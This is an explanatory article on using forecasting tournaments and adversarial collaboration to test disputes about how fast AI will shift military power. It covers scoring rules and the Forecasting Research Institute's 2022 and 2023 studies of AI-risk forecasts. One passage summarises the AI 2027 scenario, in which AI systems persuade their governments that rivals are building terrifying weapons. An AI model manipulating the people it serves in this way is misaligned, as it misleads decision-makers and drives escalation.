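# Forecasting tournaments between superforecasters and experts as a way to settle disputes over the pace of military AI

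## The dispute over how fast AI will change military power, and the tools for testing it

In a forecasting tournament, people put probabilities on future events and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Psychologists and the US intelligence community built the modern version in the early 2010s to find out who predicts world politics well. Researchers have since also used tournaments to test whether argument brings people who disagree about a distant danger closer to agreement. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a US research organisation, did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), whose participants disagreed widely about the danger from AI.

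The pace dispute is a disagreement between defence analysts, who study or plan military forces, and AI-risk researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause very large harm. They tend to differ over how soon and how abruptly AI will change the military balance between great powers. The dispute matters for defence policy because a government that expects one country to gain a decisive advantage within three years has reason to spend, negotiate and perhaps threaten differently from one that expects thirty years of gradual change.

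### The slow view and the fast view

The slow view is based on the delay between inventing a technology and putting it to use. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn argued for it in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*, published in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. They noted that cars became common only decades after Nicholas Otto built his combustion engine in 1876, and that Ford, which had not invented the engine, dominated the early market through better production. Their first argument is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or exceed human cognition, is probably not close. They based this on the weaknesses of the models of 2025, so it has to be reassessed with each new model. Their second argument, which doesn't depend on the first, is that even transformative models take effect only as fast as institutions adopt them,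 and that Washington has siloed data, old infrastructure and slow procurement. This argument would still hold if models suddenly became much more capable.

In *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, Horowitz told Schneider that the fast view rests on two questionable assumptions. The first is that AGI will arrive at a single moment and immediately bring a jump in capability. The second is that a technical breakthrough amounts to government adoption. He worried that American companies would make the breakthroughs first but China would put them to use sooner.

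*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives the fullest list of obstacles. Steckler has served as an Army aviation officer and works at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, so the two camps are not entirely separate. He identifies eight kinds of barrier: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration and human oversight. The Navy's MQ-8C Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, illustrates their combined effect. Northrop Grumman won the contract in 2012 and flew the aircraft a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019.

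Doctrine, the rules and habits that tell a force how to fight, can lag even further. The Pentagon's Replicator Initiative delivered drones relatively quickly but without new doctrine, so units received no guidance on how to use them. During the 2024 fighting with Yemen's Houthis, a US warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Modern War Journal (2026), a West Point publication, states that innovation does not by itself amount to an advantage.

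Opponents also adapt. Jamming in Ukraine has led many drone crews to control their drones through fibre-optic cables, which are immune to jamming but tether the drone to its pilot. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes, and China reportedly trains soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

Steckler allows one large exception, a total war between peers, which he expects would lower most of the barriers, though perhaps too late to help. Ukraine cut its approval time for unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks once its survival depended on it. The Pentagon is also trying to lower the barriers in peacetime. According to a commentary in the defence publication War on the Rocks, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy created a board that can waive many requirements and directed the department to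 adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. The commentary warned that access would stay confined to a few early-adopter offices unless policy, workforce and infrastructure caught up.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the non-profit AI Futures Project published in 2025, presents the fast view. In it, companies build systems in early 2027 that match human experts and automate AI research. Research then speeds up so much that superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, arrives by the end of that year. The leading country "will by default accumulate a decisive technological and military advantage". In a footnote, the AI Futures Project explains that the scenario is close to what its members consider the single most likely course of events, but that their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is somewhat later.

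In the scenario, a short lead could be decisive because AI speeds up AI research. China's project trails by two months in August 2027, when AI has multiplied the American pace of AI research by 25 and the Chinese pace by 10. At the American pace, two months of work equals about four years of ordinary research. American officials begin to ask whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless".

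The scenario also addresses the procurement objection. In 2028 the AI systems on each side persuade their governments that the rival is building terrifying weapons. Both governments set up special economic zones, waive red tape and let AI plan the factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year. By 2029 both countries have many new weapons. The AI Futures Project therefore accepts that barriers exist but expects frightened governments to remove them in about a year, which is close to Steckler's exception for existential threats. The two disagree about whether such fear would arise before a war, and about how much time factories, training and testing would still need.

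In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that destabilising AI developments "could rupture the balance of power". They say a state that alone had superintelligence could speed up all its military innovation and gain a "strategic monopoly". They also concede the slow view's central point, that a country can pioneer a technology and still fall behind by failing to integrate it.

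A thought experiment from OpenAI shows how faster science could upset long-term military plans. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. A decade of research would then produce as much progress as a century at the old rate, while the United States was still bringing into service submarines whose value depends on staying hidden. Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and decline to predict dates.

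### Capability, fielding and the balance of power

Much of the dispute comes from confusing three events: a capability comes to exist, armed forces field it, and it changes the balance of power. A laboratory can demonstrate a capability in an afternoon. Armed forces have fielded a system when their units have it, have trained on it and use it in operations. The balance of power has changed when a rival state can no longer defend, deter or win as it could before.

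The war in Iran illustrates the difference between fielding AI and changing the balance of military power. Steckler cites an intelligence official's figures that US forces could process fewer than 100 targets a day before the Maven targeting system had computer vision, about 1,000 with it, and 5,000 after Anthropic's Claude model streamlined the operators' work. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler judges that this brought no strategic success and left the American way of fighting unchanged. The war is limited evidence about the balance between great powers, because a tool that fails to subdue a weaker state like Iran might still matter between near-equals.

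The war in Ukraine is a smaller example. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of *The Economist*, told Schneider that average drone pilots hit perhaps 15 to 20% of their targets, and that AI guidance over the last stretch of flight raises the rate above 80%. This guidance is already in use, but the hardware is cheap, and Steckler notes that Russian and Ukrainian drones carry the same Nvidia processors. Because both armies can buy this advantage, it may make the war deadlier without shifting the balance between them much.

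The three events also need not happen in order. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written for Astral Codex Ten by one of the scenario's co-authors, compares a coming AI lead to a coming nuclear monopoly. If Russia learned that America would have nuclear weapons next year and Russia would not, it would have to give in or gamble on destroying the programme. The prospect would change Russia's behaviour before anyone fielded a weapon. Horowitz replies that such a gamble makes sense only if AGI is a finish line, coming second is worthless, and the attacker can see exactly what to hit and when, and he doubts all three conditions.

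It is also doubtful how long a lead would last. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* says lasting dominance depends on a breakthrough that rivals cannot copy, and notes that Chinese laboratories tend to trail American ones by only months. In *AI 2027*, the same gap is decisive. How much a few months matter depends on how fast research is moving at the time, so the size of the gap settles little by itself.

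Two people can agree on capability and still be far apart on the balance. Suppose that a defence analyst and an AI-risk researcher both give a 70% chance that AI able to automate most weapons research will exist by 2030. The analyst thinks that, if it exists, there is a 30% chance that a great power will field weapons designed with it by 2035, and that, if one does, there is a 10% chance that the balance will have shifted decisively by then. The researcher's figures for the same two steps are 80% and 60%. If we ignore routes that bypass fielding, the chance of a decisive shift is the product of the three numbers:

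- analyst: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.021, or about 2%
- researcher: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.336, or about 34%

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. News of a stronger model bears on the 70%, which these two already agree on, but does little to resolve their disagreement about the later steps. Many defence writers' doubts are about those later steps. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst whom Rodriguez interviewed, calls the US-Chinese rivalry an "adoption competition" and points out that AI accounts for roughly 1% of the US defence budget. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on assimilation, and compared a force that cannot absorb it to a diner at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

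### Questions that resolve, and how to score them

Neither side can be proved wrong about whether AI will "transform" war, because the word specifies no date or test. Vague probabilities cause the same problem. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who has done the most to develop forecasting tournaments, told an audience at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) that "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from 20% to 80%. He added that prominent experts have little to gain from giving exact numbers, because the best they can do is tie, and they lose status if they are wrong.

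A tournament begins with questions that can be resolved as yes, no or a number under a rule fixed beforehand. That rule can affect a forecast more than the subject does. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and proven forecasters it surveys repeatedly, how likely AI was to help solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2027. FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* recounts how one forecaster, Dan Mayland, checked the prize rules and found that the awarding institute waits at least two years after publication before it recognises a solution. He answered 2%, largely because of that wait, and gave 40% for 2030.

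Each participant then states a probability, and the usual measure of its accuracy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Suppose one person gives an event 80% and another gives it 30%, and it happens. The first scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the second (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. Had it not happened, they would have scored 0.64 and 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. (Brier's original formula adds up the errors on both possible answers, which doubles these figures.)

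Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% to sound bold can expect a worse score, 0.25 instead of 0.21. It takes a long run of questions to separate skill from luck, because events with a 30% chance still happen three times in ten.

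The invented analyst and researcher were also making conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event assuming that another happens. Such forecasts can show at which step two people disagree. But organisers can score one only if its condition comes true, so they cannot score a forecast about the effects of superintelligence until superintelligence exists. A high conditional probability also does not show that the assumed event causes the other. For example, a war scare could produce both rapid fielding of military AI and a shift in the military balance.

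### Where superforecasters come from

The term "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran from 2011 to 2015. Teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions about elections, conflicts, treaties and economies. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers. It recruited thousands of volunteers, trained some in probabilistic reasoning, put some into teams, and gave more weight to those with better records when it combined their forecasts. Tetlock and his collaborators called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. Good Judgment Inc, a company that runs open tournaments, has since certified others. Tetlock attributes superforecasters' success to habits such as thinking in probabilities and updating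 on new evidence, and gives little credit to inside knowledge.

Most of the tournament's questions ran for less than two years, and many for only months. It showed that some people are consistently better at forecasting near-term geopolitics, but it could not test whether they would also be better at judging a new technology ten or thirty years ahead. Much of the dispute over the pace of military AI is about that longer range.

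Superforecasters' reasoning can resemble the view that AI will change military power slowly. LEAP also asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2027. Mayland answered 2.2%, against a median of 7.3% among the experts, and guessed that he had given more weight to regulation and physical barriers. He compared AI capability to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because he expected it to grow faster than its effects on the world. This reasoning may come from good forecasting practice, or from a prior that worked well in ordinary times and would fail in an abrupt transition. The result of the 2027 question will give only slight evidence about which explanation is right.

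### Opponents who design the test together

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman disliked the academic routine in which one scholar publishes a critique, the target replies and neither concedes. He proposed adversarial collaboration, in which opponents design a study together and agree in advance what evidence would count, usually with a neutral arbiter. In 2001 he published one with Ralph Hertwig, with Mellers as arbiter. Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about when people wrongly judge a combination of two things to be more likely than one of them alone. After the experiments, they still interpreted the results differently.

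Tetlock later recommended the method for politically charged disputes in the social sciences, where each camp tends to study the question in ways that favor its own view. Nobody can run an experiment on the future military balance between the United States and China, so the two sides have to use forecasts instead. Each side states its probability for a distant event, then names earlier events that would raise or lower that probability.

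There is reason to hope that this would help with the pace dispute. Tetlock told an audience at Harvard Kennedy School that people predict poorly and then grow very confident in the explanations they build afterwards. Both camps can explain the Iran campaign in their own favor, since one can cite the fiftyfold rise in targets and the other the lack of a victory. If both sides had written down beforehand what they expected AI-aided targeting to achieve, the campaign's results would have counted against one of them.

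Some of the disagreement may also come from missing information that nearer-term events could supply. Pruet and colleagues found that none of the senior security figures they interviewed felt able to predict how AI would affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Agreed tests could at least rule out the most extreme claims. They would do less to settle a disagreement that rests on how each side expects history to work, because both sides could accept the same result and still draw different conclusions from it, as Kahneman and Hertwig did.

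## The 2022 tournament: how it worked and how far apart the groups stayed

FRI ran the XPT from June to October 2022. According to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, FRI wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade each other to change their forecasts, and whether people who are accurate on near-term questions tend to hold particular views about the long term. The tournament dealt with threats to humanity as a whole, so it is relevant to the dispute over the pace of military AI mainly as a test of the method.

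The call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, listed AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war as the main subjects, with questions covering less than three years, ten years, and thirty years or more. Ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the longest of these periods because feedback on accuracy arrives slowly and good early signs of long-run outcomes are hard to find (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). The XPT was an attempt to work around both problems.

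### The participants

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to FRI's report. Some later posts swap the two figures, including one on AI risk that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI. But Hadshar's post also gives the median forecast of 88 superforecasters on the main AI questions, so there must have been more than 80 of them.

The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biology, climate or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. About 30 AI experts, with varying expertise, answered the central questions on AI. Peter McCluskey (2023), who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he had contact with only a small fraction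 of the participants. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as the experts he met.

The two groups also differed in ways unrelated to expertise. Commenters on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out two figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members already saw AI as a leading danger. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. One commenter suggested that the experts who agreed to take part were probably unusually open to unorthodox ideas, which might raise their estimates. The experts' medians therefore come from a self-selected group and may differ from the typical view in their fields.

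The dropouts also changed the balance between the groups. FRI had planned for roughly equal numbers of superforecasters and experts, but McCluskey found that superforecasters usually made up more than 55% of those answering a question. On an optional question about the largest amount of computing power used in an AI experiment, 33 superforecasters answered and only seven experts of any kind. McCluskey suspected that the imbalance put mild peer pressure on the AI experts.

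### The four stages

Participants began by forecasting alone. This gave FRI a baseline for measuring how their forecasts changed once others had argued with them.

In the second stage, superforecasters joined teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts. This let each group pool its knowledge and correct simple misunderstandings before meeting the other. It also tested whether discussion among people with similar backgrounds would change their forecasts.

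FRI then combined the groups into mixed teams, which was the main test of persuasion. If superforecasters had given low estimates because they lacked technical knowledge, the experts could now supply it. Superforecasters could also point out how rarely catastrophes happen, in case experts had given high estimates because they neglected this. If the gap came from missing information, it should have narrowed at this stage.

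In the last stage, teams read summaries of other teams' arguments, called wikis, and participants made their final forecasts. This tested whether other teams' arguments would persuade people whose own teammates had not changed their minds. McCluskey thought the wikis added negligible insight, because other teams had rarely thought of anything important that his own had missed.

The tournament covered 59 questions. FRI assigned each participant at least 15 to focus on and encouraged them to look at more. Several of the AI questions show how hard it is to define a distant event precisely enough to resolve a forecast about it. For one, participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would judge that AGI existed. If he said nothing clear, a panel of experts would guess his opinion. McCluskey thought this was close to a good question, but he wondered how it would resolve if experts abandoned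 the concept of AGI or if an AI catastrophe killed them all. For two others, participants forecast when economic growth would exceed 15% a year. These questions avoided arguments about what counts as intelligence, but such growth might come from systems that fall short of AGI.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check in time

For questions that resolve by 2030, FRI paid participants for accuracy under a standard scoring rule. For questions that resolve later, it paid them for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for rationales that persuaded others, because participants paid only for their own accuracy would have little reason to explain their forecasts.

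*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) set out the method a year before the tournament. Tetlock was a co-author, and Ezra Karger later became FRI's research director. The organiser splits forecasters with good records into two independent teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters win larger prizes when the squared distance between their prediction and that median is smaller.

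Suppose the question is how likely some event is by 2060. The five members of the other team answer 2%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 20%, so their median is 5%. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, answer 6% and 15%.

- Ana's penalty: (0.06 − 0.05)² = 0.0001
- Ben's penalty: (0.15 − 0.05)² = 0.01

Ana wins, and the organiser can pay her the same day. Whether the event happens plays no part in the calculation.

The method relies on the idea that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to study the question carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win only if all three answers match. If all three answer zero, none of them gains by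 changing alone, because the answers would no longer match. But if everyone knows that Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie can match her only by doing it too.

This solution also requires everyone who does the work to reach the same answer. That seems doubtful for AI risk, because skilled forecasters still had very different estimates after months of work.

Their formal model shows what happens when both teams share an error. In it, each forecaster spends effort *e* and receives an estimate of the true value *θ* that is correct on average but noisy, with variance 1/*e*. The forecaster then reports *f* and receives a payoff of

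−α(*f* − *θ*)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

where α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize, *f̄* is the average of everyone's forecasts and *C*(*e*) is the cost of the effort. The best report is a weighted average of the forecaster's guess about the truth and guess about what others will say. Because everyone's information is correct on average, these two guesses are the same, so the forecaster simply reports what the evidence suggests. A larger prize makes it worth gathering better evidence.

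If everyone's information is wrong in the same direction, the two guesses still agree, and the prize goes to whoever estimates the wrong number most precisely. Suppose Ana's team and the other team have both overlooked the same evidence, and a full analysis would put the chance at 30%. Ana still wins with 6%, while a teammate who finds the evidence and reports 30% has a penalty of (0.30 − 0.05)² = 0.0625, which is 625 times Ana's. Brier scoring would eventually expose the mistake because it compares forecasts with actual outcomes, which reciprocal scoring does not. Over many events with a 30% chance, someone who always says 5% can expect an average Brier score of about 0.27, against 0.21 for someone who says 30%.

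Karger and colleagues recognised that forecasters might shift their answers towards a bias they expected in others, or withhold evidence that others were unlikely to know. To counter this, they proposed choosing people with strong records and using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a piece of evidence, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This works for an obscure article that anyone might come across, but much less well for a shared assumption, such as the belief that new technologies always spread slowly, because people's chances of noticing the error are not independent.

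The evidence that reciprocal scoring produces accurate forecasts comes from an experiment in June 2021. Karger and colleagues analysed answers from 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices for the end of that month. They told one group that it would receive Brier scores, another that its score would depend on how close its forecasts were to those of a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third that it would not be scored. On their main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with no scoring. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than Brier scoring. So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as Brier scoring when the answer is less than four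 weeks away and familiar data exist, but it is unknown whether it does so for events decades away.

According to Hadshar, the XPT changed the method by asking participants for their own forecasts and, separately, for predictions of what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Someone could therefore report a 20% chance of disaster and predict that superforecasters would say 1%, without being penalised for disagreeing with them. But the payment then rewarded participants for understanding other people's opinions and gave them little direct reason to improve their own long-range forecasts. McCluskey, however, wrote that each person's forecast was scored against the median of participants they had not interacted with. He worried that this encouraged groupthink and discouraged people from relying on evidence that is hard to put into words. If other participants understood the rule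 as he did, some may have moved their stated forecasts towards the median they expected, which would make the real disagreement larger than the results suggest.

### How far apart the groups ended

The XPT defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in the population below 5,000. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI as follows.

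| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was almost eight times the superforecasters', and their median for catastrophe was between five and six times as high. The 2050 forecasts suggest that the groups also disagreed about pace. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2050 was more than a third of their median for 2100, while the superforecasters' was only about a twelfth of theirs. For catastrophe the shares were about 42% and 34%, so the groups differed much less over its timing. These comparisons use group medians, which may come from different people at each date.

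The median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from all causes by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. FRI found that the groups were furthest apart, in percentage points, on AI and closest on nuclear war, so biological risks fell in between. The superforecasters put nuclear catastrophe at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI, but nuclear extinction at 0.074%. For biological threats their figures were 1.8% and about 0.012%, each the sum of separate forecasts for natural and engineered pathogens. FRI left these biological questions out of the main tournament because its funders were worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked them in a survey afterwards, so participants had less chance to argue about them.

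The AI gap looks less exceptional as a ratio. A reader of FRI's announcement quoted the nuclear experts' median for extinction as 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. For AI the ratio is almost eight. The AI gap still matters more to anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention, because the probabilities are higher.

Small percentages like these also depend on how the question is worded. When FRI surveyed the public, asking about extinction in odds instead of percentages lowered the typical answer by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a much weaker effect in the tournament, because most of the experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the wording could still have affected some of the lower estimates. The difference between 0.38% and 3% is best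 read as a difference in how seriously people took the danger, with less trust placed in the exact figures.

### What the groups disagreed about

In the teams' written rationales, sceptics said that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, that millions of people live in remote places which an AI would have little reason to attack, and that humans would defend themselves. They also noted the poor record of past predictions about advanced AI. Those who were worried said that an AI might need to succeed only once. They pointed to bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and said that AI might improve itself until it found some other means.

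Much of the disagreement was about what would happen after powerful AI arrived. In the survey that followed the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, and defined it as AI that can cheaply replace human labour or changes the world just as deeply. Under that assumption, the median estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among AI experts. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.) So even when both groups assumed AGI, the experts' median was six times as high, as in the earlier example of the analyst and the researcher who agree about capability but differ about its consequences. However, only about 20 AI experts answered, and the survey did not define extinction.

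McCluskey, by contrast, guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from differing expectations of how powerful AI would become. The survey doesn't rule this out, because two people who both assume AGI by 2070 may still imagine systems of very different power.

The groups disagreed less about how to allocate resources. FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters ranked nuclear risk above AI only when FRI asked them, after the tournament, to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on catastrophic risks. Hadshar suggests that superforecasters thought AI was underfunded relative to its share of the danger. People whose probability estimates differ eightfold can therefore agree on what to do next, which matters for policy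 disputes where they may never agree on the probability.

### Who was best at predicting the others

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, as measured by their reciprocal scores, tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median 0.24% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters.

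If people with higher reciprocal scores are also more accurate on distant questions, this is a reason to prefer the lower estimates, but nobody knows yet whether they are. The top fifth of AI experts was also only five people. Superforecasters did better overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, but they were no better at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have discussed forecasts with one another a lot, so their higher scores may reflect familiarity.

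Another possible explanation is that people often assume others think as they do. If most participants give low estimates, those who make this assumption will score well if their own estimates are low and badly if they are high, whoever is right about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of the study, found that strong proponents of AI risk did overestimate other people's long-range forecasts. This shows that they misjudged other people's opinions, but it is weaker evidence that they misjudged AI.

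### How little the discussion changed

By the end, few participants had changed their minds, even among the most active and despite financial incentives to persuade others. McCluskey reports that superforecasters generally became more sceptical about AI risk during the persuasion stages. That shift alone would have widened their gap with the AI experts, but the gap narrowed somewhat, so the AI experts must have lowered their estimates by more. The specialists in existential risk more broadly showed no clear pattern.

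Discussion also affected agreement differently within each group. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* tracks a question about when an advanced AI system would appear. Over the tournament, the spread (standard deviation) of the superforecasters' answers to this question fell by 38%, while the spread of the AI experts' answers rose by 35%.

The largest shift in a group's median that McCluskey describes was in the expected cost of computing power for the largest AI experiment, where the AI experts' median fell from $10 billion to $180 million. The groups converged more on this than on most other AI questions. He thought the change probably meant something important but was unsure what. Teammates may have corrected a misreading of the question or supplied a known price, since a cost, unlike the chance of extinction, can be looked up. Even so, McCluskey didn't expect the answer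 to change many people's beliefs about catastrophe. By the end, the participants least worried about AI expected a cost of $100 million in 2030 and the most worried expected $156 million, a small difference compared with their disagreement over extinction.

The 2025 version, in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, also reports that neither side materially moved the other. It differs from FRI's 2023 announcement mainly in offering an explanation. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when no outcome will embarrass them soon. As evidence, they report that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. That pattern fits their explanation, but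 it also fits an honest belief that AI will change little for some years and then change a great deal.

### Complaints about the exchange

The groups' failure to converge is informative only if the participants had a real chance to persuade each other, and several people doubted that they had. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before the tournament. He thought a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little for even a clever person to absorb those arguments. He also accepted that the disagreement between the two groups was real and strong, so he did not attribute the whole result to the format.

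McCluskey's account supports part of this. He thought the effort was spread too thinly over the 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. The persuasion phases lasted almost three months, but discussion was mostly no longer useful after a couple of weeks. Participants had to go through many pages on the website to find new comments, and they often entered forecasts in the wrong order, which hid the forecasts from their teammates.

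McCluskey also reported that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His main success was with someone who thought it was a mystery how an AI could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But the man probably had other similar doubts that he never described. If most people's scepticism rests on several such doubts, removing one will hardly change their forecast.

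Other participants, commenting on FRI's announcement, blamed the written format. One had changed their mind in many conversations but perhaps never in a comment thread, and had wanted calls to explore the disagreements properly. Another said they often waited more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This participant described their teammates as "just a dozen of mostly anonymous usernames" and said many of the teammates' notes were hastily written. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people more stubborn.

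An expert who replied to McCluskey did find some value in the discussion. The expert remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by mentioning considerations they had missed and partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions, but conceded that this had made little difference overall. These accounts all come from people who chose to write about the tournament, and each of them saw only part of it. The accounts agree well enough to show that the discussion was shallower than its length suggests, but they can't show that a deeper one would have brought the groups together.

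FRI designed its next study partly to test this criticism. According to FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the study ran in April and May 2023, focused on why people disagree about AI risk, and added video calls to the written discussion.

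## The 2023 adversarial collaboration and its search for questions that would change minds

The follow-up study replaced the XPT's 59 questions with one main question, whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI recruited people who disagreed strongly about the answer and gave them eight weeks to look for nearer-term events that would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in the December 2025 issue of *Risk Analysis*.

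An existential catastrophe meant human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with world output staying below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million. The XPT had asked about extinction and about the death of a tenth of humanity, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

### The participants and their eight weeks

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. All had taken part in the XPT and had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. FRI chose people whose written reasoning had stood out to its researchers or to other participants.

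The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well, and FRI expected each of them to give a forecast above 10%. FRI started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then searched more widely. Several had good public records on short-run forecasting questions.

This recruitment addressed one complaint about the XPT, that few participants could argue the case for AI risk well. But it also meant that the funder's staff helped choose who would argue one side, and that both groups held views at the extremes. The XPT's AI experts had given a median probability of 3% for extinction, whereas the concerned group started at 25% for a slightly broader outcome. Although the study is good evidence of how committed opponents respond to each other, it is therefore poor evidence of what a typical AI expert thinks.

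FRI paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant. The sceptics also read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays on transformative AI by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky, and other material that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them attended three question sessions with AI-risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The sceptics therefore had more opportunity than the concerned participants to be persuaded by exposure to the arguments.

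Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers should change someone's long-term forecast. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. Most of the remaining discussion was on an online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange became combative.

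Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks FRI picked around 11 of the most promising and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each one. This produced 33 questions, all due to resolve by 2030. FRI turned the best ideas into four questions with more detailed rules and asked participants to spend about an hour on each. Three were also due to resolve by 2030, and the fourth was about economic growth up to 2070.

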